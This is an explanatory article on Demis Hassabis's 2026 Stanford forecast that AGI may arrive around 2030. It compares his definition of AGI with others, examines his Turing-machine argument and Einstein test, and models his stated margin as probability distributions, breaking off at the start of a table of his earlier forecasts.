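# Demis Hassabis's forecast at Stanford that AGI could arrive around 2030

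## What Hassabis said at Stanford, and when

On 22 May 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, told an audience at Stanford University that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was only a few years away, "maybe" 2030, plus or minus a year. He uses the term to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. He expected AGI to begin a new human era and wanted regulation that could keep pace with it.

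Hassabis made the forecast in a conversation with Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, at the university's Graduate School of Business. According to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026), the school's AI@GSB series hosted the event with the School of Medicine, and the business school's dean, Sarah Soule, introduced Hassabis. Much of the conversation was about his career and the uses of AI in biology. He gave the date in part of one sentence, near the middle of the transcript that McDowell (2026), a producer at the school, published afterwards.

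### Hassabis and his two-step plan

Hassabis was a chess prodigy as a child and worked in the video games industry in the 1990s. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience, in which he showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on, had lost the ability to imagine a rich scene as well as to recall the past. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, in 2023, according to Fast Company Middle East.

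The business plan Hassabis took to British investors in 2010 had two lines: "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else". He told Levin that people were confused, but that the founders meant it. Solving intelligence meant building AGI and, ideally, understanding the human mind along the way. He meant "everything else" to include, first of all, the big open questions in science and medicine.

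DeepMind began with games. Its first well-known program learned to play Atari games of the 1970s from only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. The program could not win a point at Pong for what felt to Hassabis like six months, though he said it may have been two. Meanwhile, the company was running out of its couple of million dollars. Then the program won a point, and before long it was winning games. In 2016 AlphaGo, a later program built on the same ideas, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with strategies that professional players had never found.

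Hassabis had been waiting for a machine to produce a new idea of that kind before he turned to science, and he started AlphaFold as soon as the team came home. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape into which a protein folds. Biologists had determined about 150,000 of these structures over 50 years of laboratory work. DeepMind used them to train the system, then ran it on about 200 million proteins and put the results online for anyone to use. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

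People listen when he names a year in large part because of this history. The problems he worked on had clear measures of success, as Levin remarked of protein folding. Games have scores, and biologists can check a predicted structure against a measured one, but there is no agreed test of this kind for AGI.

### The vocabulary of the talk

Hassabis was speaking to an audience that mostly knew AI terminology. A model is a program that has learned its behaviour from data, unlike older software, which followed rules a programmer wrote. Google's main models are called Gemini. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models, and the companies that build them, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, are called frontier labs.

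Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. The firm Artificial Analysis, for instance, publishes an index of overall performance. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that in August 2026 the firm ranked Google's strongest released model behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

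An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions with tools, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. According to The Stanford Daily, Hassabis gave the example of an agent that books a week's holiday across 20 websites. He also imagined one that runs a research programme to develop a drug. When he explained why he had begun to speak so urgently, he pointed first to the progress of agents during 2026.

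### The dates

The Stanford Daily reported on Friday 29 May that the talk took place "last Friday", meaning 22 May. The conversation fits that date, because Levin told Hassabis that he had been in the news "this week" for a remark at a big Google event. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) dates that event, the company's annual I/O conference, to Tuesday of that week, 19 May.

Most people outside the room heard of the forecast later. *Google DeepMind CEO Says We Don't Have Much Time to Prepare* (2026), a news story from June, reports that the school posted the video on a Tuesday. That was probably 2 June, since a machine-made summary of the video, Recall's *A Conversation with Demis Hassabis, Co-Founder and CEO of Google DeepMind* (2026), is dated 5 June. The transcript followed on 18 June. Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*, from early June, dates the event to "last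 week", perhaps because its writer mistook the video's release date for the date of the talk.

Accounts that date the talk to July are wrong. In July, Hassabis published an essay proposing a standards body for frontier AI, which Constantin (2026) covered on 14 July in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. The conversation at Stanford shows that the talk came before the essay. Hassabis told Levin that he had some ideas about regulation and would probably talk about them later in the year, and Levin replied that he looked forward to the plan.

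### How the forecast came up

Three days earlier, Hassabis had closed the I/O keynote by talking about the "foothills of the singularity". He uses "singularity" to mean the era around the arrival of AGI. He chose the phrase deliberately. A few hours after the event, he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, "We debated it back and forth," and said he had wanted to be authentic about what he was thinking.

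The press mostly repeated a short version, that humanity is in the foothills now. In the keynote wording that Reece (2026) quotes, Hassabis was a little more careful, saying that people looking back at this time will realise they were standing in the foothills. At Stanford, Levin quoted the short version, joked that Google's press team might not have been thrilled, and asked what Hassabis had meant. Hassabis gave the full sentence and added that he meant looking back from ten years on.

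He then distinguished AGI, the technology, from the era it would open, which he wanted the word "singularity" to describe. He gave the date for AGI as part of explaining a phrase. Levin had not asked when AGI would come, and he did not ask how confident Hassabis was or what would count as its arrival.

Hassabis then explained why he had made the remark in public. He said agents had become useful in people's work that year, although they were still at an early stage, and several developments he had thought were further off were coming together. He said society needed to hear this because there was not long to prepare.

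Hassabis predicted that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and unfold ten times faster, fitting a century of change into a decade. He thought even this was probably too low. When Levin brought up surveys showing that Americans view AI very negatively, Hassabis answered that the public was right to be concerned, that some of his peers spoke with far too much certainty, and that the industry should stop talking about curing cancer and cure it. He described a double race, between companies and between the United States and China, in which a lab that spends longer on safety loses ground to one that does not. He wanted some form of government involvement urgently, but with light regulation that could change as fast as the technology and that drew on what the leading labs were seeing.

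### Which wording is secure

The school warns that its transcript is machine-generated and may contain errors. One error is in the forecast itself, which appears as "20, 30 plus or minus a year". This means the year 2030, not twenty or thirty years, since Hassabis has just said that AGI is only a few years away, and both Business Chief and the June news story give the year as 2030.

He gave the same forecast elsewhere. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), an interview from the week after the talk, he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now saw 2029 as a possibility. Fast Company Middle East quotes him with the same year and margin as at Stanford. The year, the margin and the "maybe" can all be considered accurately reported. The "maybe" and the margin are the easiest parts to lose in retelling. Business Chief, for example, quotes the sentence correctly but paraphrases it as AGI emerging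 "by 2030", which makes the middle of his range a deadline and omits 2031.

Most of the transcript's other errors are harmless. Seoul, where AlphaGo played its match, appears as "SOL", and a student appears to greet the speaker as Dennis. But at least one error seems to reverse Hassabis's meaning. In his complaint about other AI leaders, the transcript has him calling them "very careful with their communication" and also far too certain. He must have meant that they were not careful, or that they ought to be. The video is a safer source than the transcript for any argument that depends on a single word of the talk.

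A harder problem is that The Stanford Daily quotes things that the published transcript does not contain at all. Its headline phrase, "species-level transition", is one of them, and so is the warning that humanity has "little margin for error" over the next decade. The newspaper also has Hassabis:

- comparing AI with nuclear weapons and climate change as a matter for international coordination;
- asking supporters of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and run, how they would deal with the "bad actor problem";
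- backing periodic independent evaluations of what models can do, alongside the existing rules for fields such as driving and medicine;
- closing with the hope that people will not become a "passive recipient" of the technology.

The school may have cut these passages when it edited the recording for its podcast, or the reporter may have heard them at another point in the visit. Recall's summary of the video also lacks them, but this is weak evidence because summaries leave out a lot. The newspaper's account is also inexact in at least one place. It says the early DeepMind program failed to win a game of Pong, but Hassabis said it failed to win a point.

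These remarks are best read as one student reporter's account of the talk. They fit what Hassabis said in the parts that the school published, and none of this suggests that the reporter made anything up. The four claims that matter most here (the date, the new era, the comparison with the Industrial Revolution and the call for adaptable regulation) are all in the transcript.

### His change of role in August 2026

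Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind, a frontier AI lab, when he made the forecast. Ten weeks later, on 5 August 2026, he gave up that post and became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Nobody took the title of chief executive of DeepMind.

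The company explained the move by saying that AGI was near. Pichai and Hassabis published their notes to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time to concentrate on the big picture and to influence what was coming. Pichai wrote that they had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis focus entirely on shaping the future of AGI.

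Reporters focused instead on Google's difficulties. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported the news alongside the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro, the company's next flagship model, and the loss of senior researchers, including Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, who went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis and went to Anthropic. At the I/O conference where Hassabis spoke of the foothills, Google had announced Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it the following month, but it was still unreleased in early August.

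Nolan's longer article five days later cited three anonymous DeepMind engineers, who said power was moving from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's California headquarters. A Google spokesperson disputed this. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) listed the same pressures on the company but noted that Google had not attributed the change to any delay. It also quoted Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, as saying that Google needed to catch up in coding, while Hassabis cared more about longer-range research.

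Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the change meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind from day to day. Hassabis supported this in his own note, where he described the Gemini models as having been in Kavukcuoglu's hands "for a while". It is harder to tell how far the delays hastened the formal change. The evidence that they did is the timing and what unnamed employees inferred from it, and Hassabis had an obvious reason of his own to want out of daily management, since he believes AGI is a few years off. He was no more cautious about dates after taking up the new post, when Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he expected AGI within two to three years.

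## What Hassabis means by AGI

In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis defines AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". He has used much the same wording for years. In a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science on 17 February, transcribed in IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he said that his definition had not changed since he began working on AI 20 to 30 years ago. He uses the brain as his standard because it is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible.

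Hassabis means more by this than an average person's abilities. He gave his fullest account in an interview with James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, published as *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). There he compared machines with the brain's architecture, which all people share, rather than with any one person. That architecture evolved for hunting and gathering, and it has since produced jets, computers and the work of every great artist and scientist. Hassabis thinks nobody will know for sure that they have built a fully general system until it matches all of that, which no single person does.

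In September 2025 Hassabis told the All-In Summit, a technology conference, that AGI would have to understand the physical world as well as language and mathematics, according to Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025). This is one reason DeepMind builds world models, which learn to predict how an environment will behave.

For Hassabis, AGI also has to be consistent. He often points out that models which earn gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad can still make mistakes in elementary maths if someone words the question oddly. At the summit he dismissed other companies' talk of "PhD intelligences" as nonsense, because the models had only some abilities at that level. Models have improved much since then, but they are still uneven. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra could work alone for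 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%.

The hardest requirement is original thought. Hassabis considers asking the right question the hardest part of science, so he wants a system that can propose a hypothesis worth testing. AlphaGo found new strategies for Go, but he asks whether a machine could invent a game as elegant as Go. He told Manyika that he would want several inventions at this level before a system became a candidate for AGI. He would then want exhaustive tests for gaps in its abilities.

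### The Turing machine argument

Hassabis argues from computer science that a machine can meet this standard. He gave a short version of the argument at Stanford, when a student asked what AI should never touch, and a longer one to Manyika.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one square at a time. A finite table of rules uses the current symbol and the device's state to determine which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. Turing proved that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape contains the other machine's rules, which is why the same computer can run any program. Computer scientists generally accept that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Nobody can prove this, because "procedure" is an informal idea, but every serious attempt to define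 it differently has led to the same set of computable functions.

Hassabis's argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is approximately a Turing machine.
2. A Turing machine can compute anything that is computable.
3. Most things in the universe, leaving aside quantum ones, are computable.

He concludes that people can apply their minds to almost anything, and he thinks this explains how they built modern civilisation. He says the AI systems that he and others are building will also be "Turing powerful", in the wording McDowell published, so they should have the same range.

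The second premise is close to a definition. The first is true in one direction, since a person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any Turing machine's rules. Hassabis's conclusion depends on the other direction, that a Turing machine can do everything a brain does, but he did not argue for it at Stanford. Most neuroscientists and AI researchers assume it is true. The best-known dissenter, the physicist Roger Penrose, has argued for decades that mathematical insight is not a computation.

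The third premise makes an exception for quantum systems because of the time needed to simulate them. An ordinary computer can do it, but the work generally grows exponentially with the number of particles. Hassabis suspects that classical machines can model more of nature than physicists expect. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he gave the example of flowing liquids, whose equations take a lot of computation to solve, and pointed to Veo, Google's video model. He told Manyika that such models had learned "some kind of intuitive physics" from video. This is some evidence for his view, though a simulated splash can look right without being accurate enough for engineering.

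Even if all three premises hold, it doesn't follow that anyone can build AGI soon. A home computer from 1980 was also as powerful as a Turing machine, apart from its limited memory, and nobody could have made it intelligent. A task is computable if some program for it exists, but that program might take longer than the age of the universe to run, or there might be no practical way to find it.

Hassabis accepts most of this. He told Manyika that Turing's machine needs infinite time and memory, and that no practical system can be optimised for every task. He was referring to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. He also suspects that P is not equal to NP, meaning that for some problems a computer can quickly check an answer but not find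 one.

Hassabis gets from "possible" to "practical" by also claiming that nature has structure which neural networks can learn. An average protein could fold in about 10^300 ways, and Go has about 10^170 positions, too many for any computer to go through. AlphaFold and AlphaGo did most of their computing during training, when they learned which small part of the possibilities was worth searching. Hassabis thinks this approach should work for many natural systems, because whatever has evolved and survived tends to have a stable pattern.

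AlphaFold and AlphaGo are evidence for this, but only for a certain kind of problem. Hassabis told Manyika that he looks for problems with a vast space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Inventing a game as elegant as Go has no such objective, and neither does matching all the capabilities of the brain. He called it "an open empirical question" whether enlarging today's models would be enough. The Turing argument is a decent answer to people who think machine intelligence is impossible in principle, but it isn't a reason to expect AGI in 2030 rather than 2130.

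### How others define AGI

The term AGI is older than DeepMind. According to Huxiu, the physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in a little-noticed article on military technology. A few years later Shane Legg, Hassabis's future co-founder, independently suggested it as the title for a book about machines with general abilities.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, points out that such a system has to cover a wide range of work, do it better than people and need little supervision, but does not have to think as people do. Hassabis defines AGI by what a mind can do rather than by the economic value of its work. A system that took over most office work but never had an original scientific idea would therefore be AGI only by OpenAI's definition.

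In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed defining AGI by levels instead of a single threshold. Their paper, "Levels of AGI", rates a system's generality separately from its performance. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It is "emerging" if it does them about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and "competent" if it reaches at least the median of skilled adults. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. The paper rated the chatbots of the time as emerging AGI. Hassabis's standard would be near the top of this scale, since he expects AGI to match what the best human minds have done.

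Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, finds the phrase "a wide range" of tasks too vague. DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) has since set out the specific aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match and a way to evaluate systems on them. This is in effect a testable version of Hassabis's definition.

Legg sets a lower bar with "Minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. He distinguishes this from "full AGI", which could also achieve exceptional feats, such as developing new theories in physics. Hassabis's AGI is roughly Legg's full AGI, so they can give different dates without disagreeing about the technology.

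The most detailed definition comes from outside the big labs. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count an AI as AGI if it is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They don't require it to have physical abilities or the combined knowledge and skills of all educated adults. They took ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists have derived from a century of test results. They divide each ability into narrower skills, for which they adapted tests that psychologists use on people. Each broad ability counts for 10% of the total score, and an AI must score 100% to qualify as AGI.

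| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

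The most striking result is that both models scored zero on memory storage. The tests include asking a model about the plot of a film it watched last weekend or an address someone mentioned earlier in the day, and neither model could retain new information like this.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed GPT-5's 57% as the latest score, although GPT-5 was a year old. The figure is probably well out of date. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from simple feedback, and GPT-6 Astra has since done roughly this in unfamiliar games. The total also isn't a good measure of how far a system is from AGI, because a system could score 90% without being able to store memories, and the last 10% might be the hardest.

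### The Einstein test

Hassabis has proposed testing an AI system's originality by training it only on what people knew before a certain year and seeing whether it can come up with relativity as Einstein did.

Reports give different years. Kanchwala gives 1911, with general relativity as the target. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, gives 1901, with Einstein's 1905 papers as the target, and dates the proposal to February 2026. Hassabis has used both years. At the All-In Summit in September 2025, he said 1901 and special relativity. He told Manyika 1910 and general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. At the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026, he said 1911 and general relativity (the transcript misprints 1915 as 1950). By May he had returned to 1901, according to the interview summary *Demis Hassabis on AGI's Imminent Arrival and AI's Scientific Transformation* (2026).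 The idea therefore predates 2026, and he seems to treat the year as an illustration.

The choice of cutoff year matters to anyone who wants to run the test, though. By 1901 physicists had Maxwell's theory of light, the failure of experiments to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and much of the mathematics of special relativity. They lacked Einstein's willingness to give up absolute time. The cutoff for general relativity, 1911, comes after Einstein had started work on the theory. In 1907 he had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and the geometry he would need was also in print. A system trained up to 1911 would have to connect the two and find the right equations, which took Einstein until late 1915.

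Running the test properly would be difficult. Old books come with modern introductions, and library catalogues contain wrong dates, so later physics could easily leak into the training data. The questions can also reveal later physics. A physicist who asks the system what follows if the speed of light is the same for every observer has already supplied one of the two postulates of special relativity. And if the system produces a thousand theories and a modern physicist picks out the right one, the physicist deserves some of the credit.

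There is also not much early text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, spent about a month training a small model on roughly 22 billion words from before 1900, together with physics writing of the period. Frontier models learn from trillions of words. When Hla gave the model experimental results from the time, it sometimes reached good conclusions, such as that light must be made of "disconnected parts", which is close to the later idea of photons. At other times it explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. The model was so small that its failure is weak evidence about what a frontier lab could achieve with the same text. But there might not be enough text from before 1911 to train a capable model of today's kind, and the system would then fail for lack of data, whatever its capacity for original thought.

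A simpler alternative is to look for new discoveries, since an answer that no one knows can't leak. Hassabis also wants this kind of evidence, such as new physics or a conjecture that mathematicians agree is deeply meaningful. The drawback is that experts may need years to judge a new theory, whereas they can check a rediscovery of general relativity against the known theory.

Almost everyone would fail the Einstein test, including most physicists of 1911, who had the same knowledge as Einstein. A system could therefore fail it and still be AGI by Legg's minimal standard, or that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Hassabis can answer that his standard is the architecture of the brain, and that Einstein's brain had the same architecture as everyone else's. This is consistent, but it requires AGI to do what only a handful of people have ever done. In India he called it "a true test" of a full AGI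 system, but passing wouldn't be enough to show that a system is AGI either, because a brilliant theoretical physicist might be hopeless at planning or unable to learn a new game. His answer to Manyika, that he wants both flashes of invention and a thorough search for gaps, is easier to defend.

### Two hard cases

Proving a famous theorem under a mathematician's guidance, as Claude did with the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, hardly counts towards AGI under any of these definitions, although most people would call it a sign of very high intelligence. It earns nothing extra on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. OpenAI's definition covers most kinds of valuable work, and this is only one kind, done with a person in charge. Morris and colleagues would classify it as outstanding performance in a narrow area.

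A proof comes closest to earning credit under Hassabis's definition, because it can contain original ideas. But he told Manyika that solving a hard problem is a lesser achievement than posing one, and his example of a conjecture worth posing was the Riemann hypothesis itself, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. How much originality the model showed depends on which ideas came from it and which came from the mathematician, and that can be hard to establish afterwards, even for the people involved.

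The definitions differ more over an agent that does a day's programming but learns nothing from it. Hassabis's definition excludes this agent, since he lists continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, among the things today's systems lack. The agent probably fails Legg's minimal standard too, because people typically remember what they did the day before. Under the scoring system of Hendrycks and colleagues, it loses most or all of the 10% for memory storage.

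OpenAI's charter doesn't mention learning. Similar agents would meet its condition if they could outdo people at most paid work, even if engineers had to give each agent written notes every morning. They might not be able to, since people get better at a job over months and much valuable work depends on that. But a company might well manage with good notes. The choice of definition matters most in this case, because a business could replace much of its staff with systems that Hassabis would not call AGI.

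### Claims that AGI is already here

Several people said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Fried (2026) took the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* from a greeting by the company's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman was more guarded in the rest of the briefing, where he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

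Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) linked OpenAI's announcement to the charter's definition, but Brockman hadn't relied on it, and it would have been hard to argue that Astra met it. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra scored 97.6% on a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on one of office processes. Benchmarks don't directly measure how well a system would do a job, and some of these scores may be higher than an average person's. Still, they don't look like the results of a system that outperforms people at most valuable work.

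*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research firm Forrester, does define AGI, as software that pursues goals on its own across different domains "by learning new skills, collaborating with humans and machines, and building software tools". Forrester had published this definition in August 2025, along with four stages of AGI, and it judged that Astra had just reached the lowest. That stage only requires a system to work within one domain under close supervision. Forrester also conceded that what Astra learns "dies with the run", so its AGI is much like the forgetful programmer. The claim is honest and true by Forrester's definition, but it has little bearing on Hassabis's forecast.

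Much of the excitement was about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a model into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. With that software, it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Astra comes close to this within the games, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

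Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus drew up a list of ten tasks with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of these tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and accuses sceptics of raising their standards as models improve. Some people have surely done that, but Hassabis has not. His standard was this high before any model came near it, and in October, a month after Astra's release, he still put AGI two to three years away.

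### Consciousness and the "second Rubicon"

Hassabis leaves consciousness out of his definition. At Stanford he said he did not think current systems were conscious, though others disagree, and that neither philosophers nor neuroscientists had posed the problem well. He would like the first AGI systems to be tools, which scientists and philosophers could use to define consciousness rigorously and test machines against that definition. Society could then decide whether to cross what he called the "second Rubicon" and make entities that at least seem conscious. He thinks each step is enormous and that taking both at once would be a mistake.

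This plan assumes that builders can choose whether a system is conscious. Many philosophers of mind are functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. If they are right, a system with every cognitive capability of the brain might be conscious whether or not anyone intended it, and crossing one of the two Rubicons could mean crossing both. This possibility is harder for Hassabis to dismiss because he thinks the brain is roughly a Turing machine. If thinking is a computation that a machine can reproduce, it is natural to wonder why experience should be different.

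Nobody raised this objection at Stanford. The closest Hassabis came to answering it was to say that intelligence and consciousness are "dissociable", so that a system can have the first without the second. This claim has some merit, since two programs can give the same answers by very different processes, and few people suspect that AlphaFold has experiences, though it predicts protein structures far better than any biologist. But AlphaFold does only one task, and nobody has yet built a system with all the abilities of the brain, so nobody knows whether intelligence and consciousness can be separated at that level. On Hassabis's timetable, the rigorous definition would come only after the tools exist.

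His remarks about what seems conscious are better supported, because a company can decide whether its chatbot talks as if it had feelings. Hassabis told the students that they could probably sense the labs' different opinions on this when they used the leading chatbots.

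## What "2030, plus or minus a year" asserts, and how the date has moved

At Stanford, Hassabis gave a central year and a margin but no probability, so his forecast is incomplete. When a pollster reports 52% plus or minus three points, the margin usually comes from a 95% interval. Hassabis didn't say how likely he thought AGI was to arrive within his margin.

Blizine (2026) reports that Hassabis had already used the same wording two days before his Stanford appearance, in an onstage interview with Axios co-founder Mike Allen. He also seems to have probabilities in mind. In April he told the podcast host Harry Stebbings, in an interview transcribed by Versolexis, that he had "a probability distribution around the timings", but he didn't describe it.

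### Putting numbers on the margin

If the forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on mid-2030, the margin runs from mid-2029 to mid-2031. The curve's standard deviation, which measures its width, depends on how much of the probability the margin is meant to hold, and the forecast doesn't specify this.

Suppose first that Hassabis was 80% sure of his range. The middle 80% of a normal distribution lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so one year equals 1.28 standard deviations, and one standard deviation is about 0.78 years. The end of 2028 is a year and a half, or 1.92 standard deviations, before the centre in mid-2030, so the chance that AGI arrives by then is about 3%. The chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 is 74%.

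If he was only 50% sure, the standard deviation would be about 1.5 years, because the middle half of a normal distribution lies within 0.67 standard deviations of the centre. The chance of AGI by the end of 2028 would rise to 16%, and the chance by the end of 2030 would fall to 63%.

The two readings give fairly similar probabilities for 2030, but their probabilities for 2028 differ by a factor of almost six. This difference matters because a government might reasonably ignore a 3% chance of having only two and a half years to prepare for AGI, but would be foolish to ignore a 16% chance.

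He may also have meant whole calendar years, so any time in 2029, 2030 or 2031. The margin would then be a year and a half on each side, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 would be 10% if he was 80% sure of the range, or 25% if he was 50% sure.

The rest of the Stanford talk slightly favours a wide reading. In McDowell's transcript, Hassabis complains about peers who are too certain and says there is "huge uncertainty", but he was talking about AI's effects on society, and someone can be very unsure of those while being fairly sure of the date. He also told Stebbings there was "a very good chance" of AGI within five years, meaning by April 2031. That fits either reading, because the chance by that month is 85% on the 80% reading and 70% on the 50% reading, and people call both "very good".

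The AI Corner, a newsletter, reports that in another 2026 interview, with the computer scientist Wendy Hall, Hassabis put the odds of AGI by 2030 at 50%. It quotes him directly only as saying "around four or five years... so around 2030", so the 50% depends on the newsletter's paraphrase. If "by 2030" means by the end of that year, the 50% puts his median arrival date half a year later than the centre of the Stanford range. It is also lower than the 63% or 74% that the bell curves imply for the end of 2030.

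The two spoken answers differ by only half a year, and Hassabis may have been speaking loosely. But both can be true of a single lopsided distribution. A bell curve is a poor model of a technology's arrival date, because AGI can't arrive in the past but could easily be decades late. A better curve has a long right tail, which puts the median later than the most likely date.

A lognormal distribution that starts on the day of the Stanford talk, peaks in mid-2030 and has its median at the end of 2030 has almost exactly half of its probability between mid-2029 and mid-2031. If Hassabis's forecast followed this distribution, "2030, plus or minus a year" would be his most likely date with a 50% interval around it, and "50% by 2030" would be his median.

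| Chance that AGI has arrived by | Bell curve, margin holds 80% | Bell curve, margin holds 50% | Lopsided curve, median at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 3% | 16% | 5% |
| Spring 2029 | 6% | 21% | 9% |
| End of 2030 | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| End of 2031 | 97% | 84% | 72% |
| End of 2033 | over 99.9% | 99% | 93% |

There is no evidence that Hassabis has this particular curve in mind, but a long tail is consistent with his other statements. He told Stebbings there might be "a 50/50 chance" that AGI needs breakthroughs that haven't been made yet, and nobody can predict to within a year when those would happen.

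### His forecasts since 2010

Hassabis says that he and his co-founders expected from the beginning that AGI would arrive in about 2030. He told Stebbings that Shane Legg used to write blog posts predicting when AGI would come, and that the founders extrapolated the growth of computing power and the progress of algorithms. They concluded in 2010 that it would take around 20 years. Hassabis thought in April that they were "pretty much on track".

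If Hassabis remembers this correctly, it is to his credit. Forecasters keep saying that some technologies are 20 years away, even as the years pass. Hassabis kept the same date, which was 20 years away when he started and four years away by the time of the Stanford talk. But a forecaster can also keep the same date for 16 years because he has stopped reconsidering it, and Hassabis's forecasts varied more in between than his summary suggests.

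In 2023 and 2024 Hassabis mostly spoke of AGI as possible within about a decade. In 2025 his estimates varied. Zanny Minton Beddoes, who moderated a conversation with him in Paris, later recalled in a World Economic Forum transcript that he had put the chance at 50% by the end of the decade. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, reported a 50% chance within the next five to ten years. In July he again gave a 50% chance by 2030 in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, as summarised in *Timeline for AGI* (2025). Around December he returned to five to ten years, according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*.

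These statements can't all be the same forecast. Five to ten years from December 2025 means the end of 2030 to the end of 2035, with a midpoint in 2033. A month later, at Davos, Minton Beddoes asked Hassabis if he stood by the 50% probability he had given in Paris, and he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Even "the end of the decade" is ambiguous, since some people mean the end of 2029 and others the end of 2030.

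| When | What he said | In calendar years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 20 years (as he recalled in 2026) | About 2030 | Versolexis |
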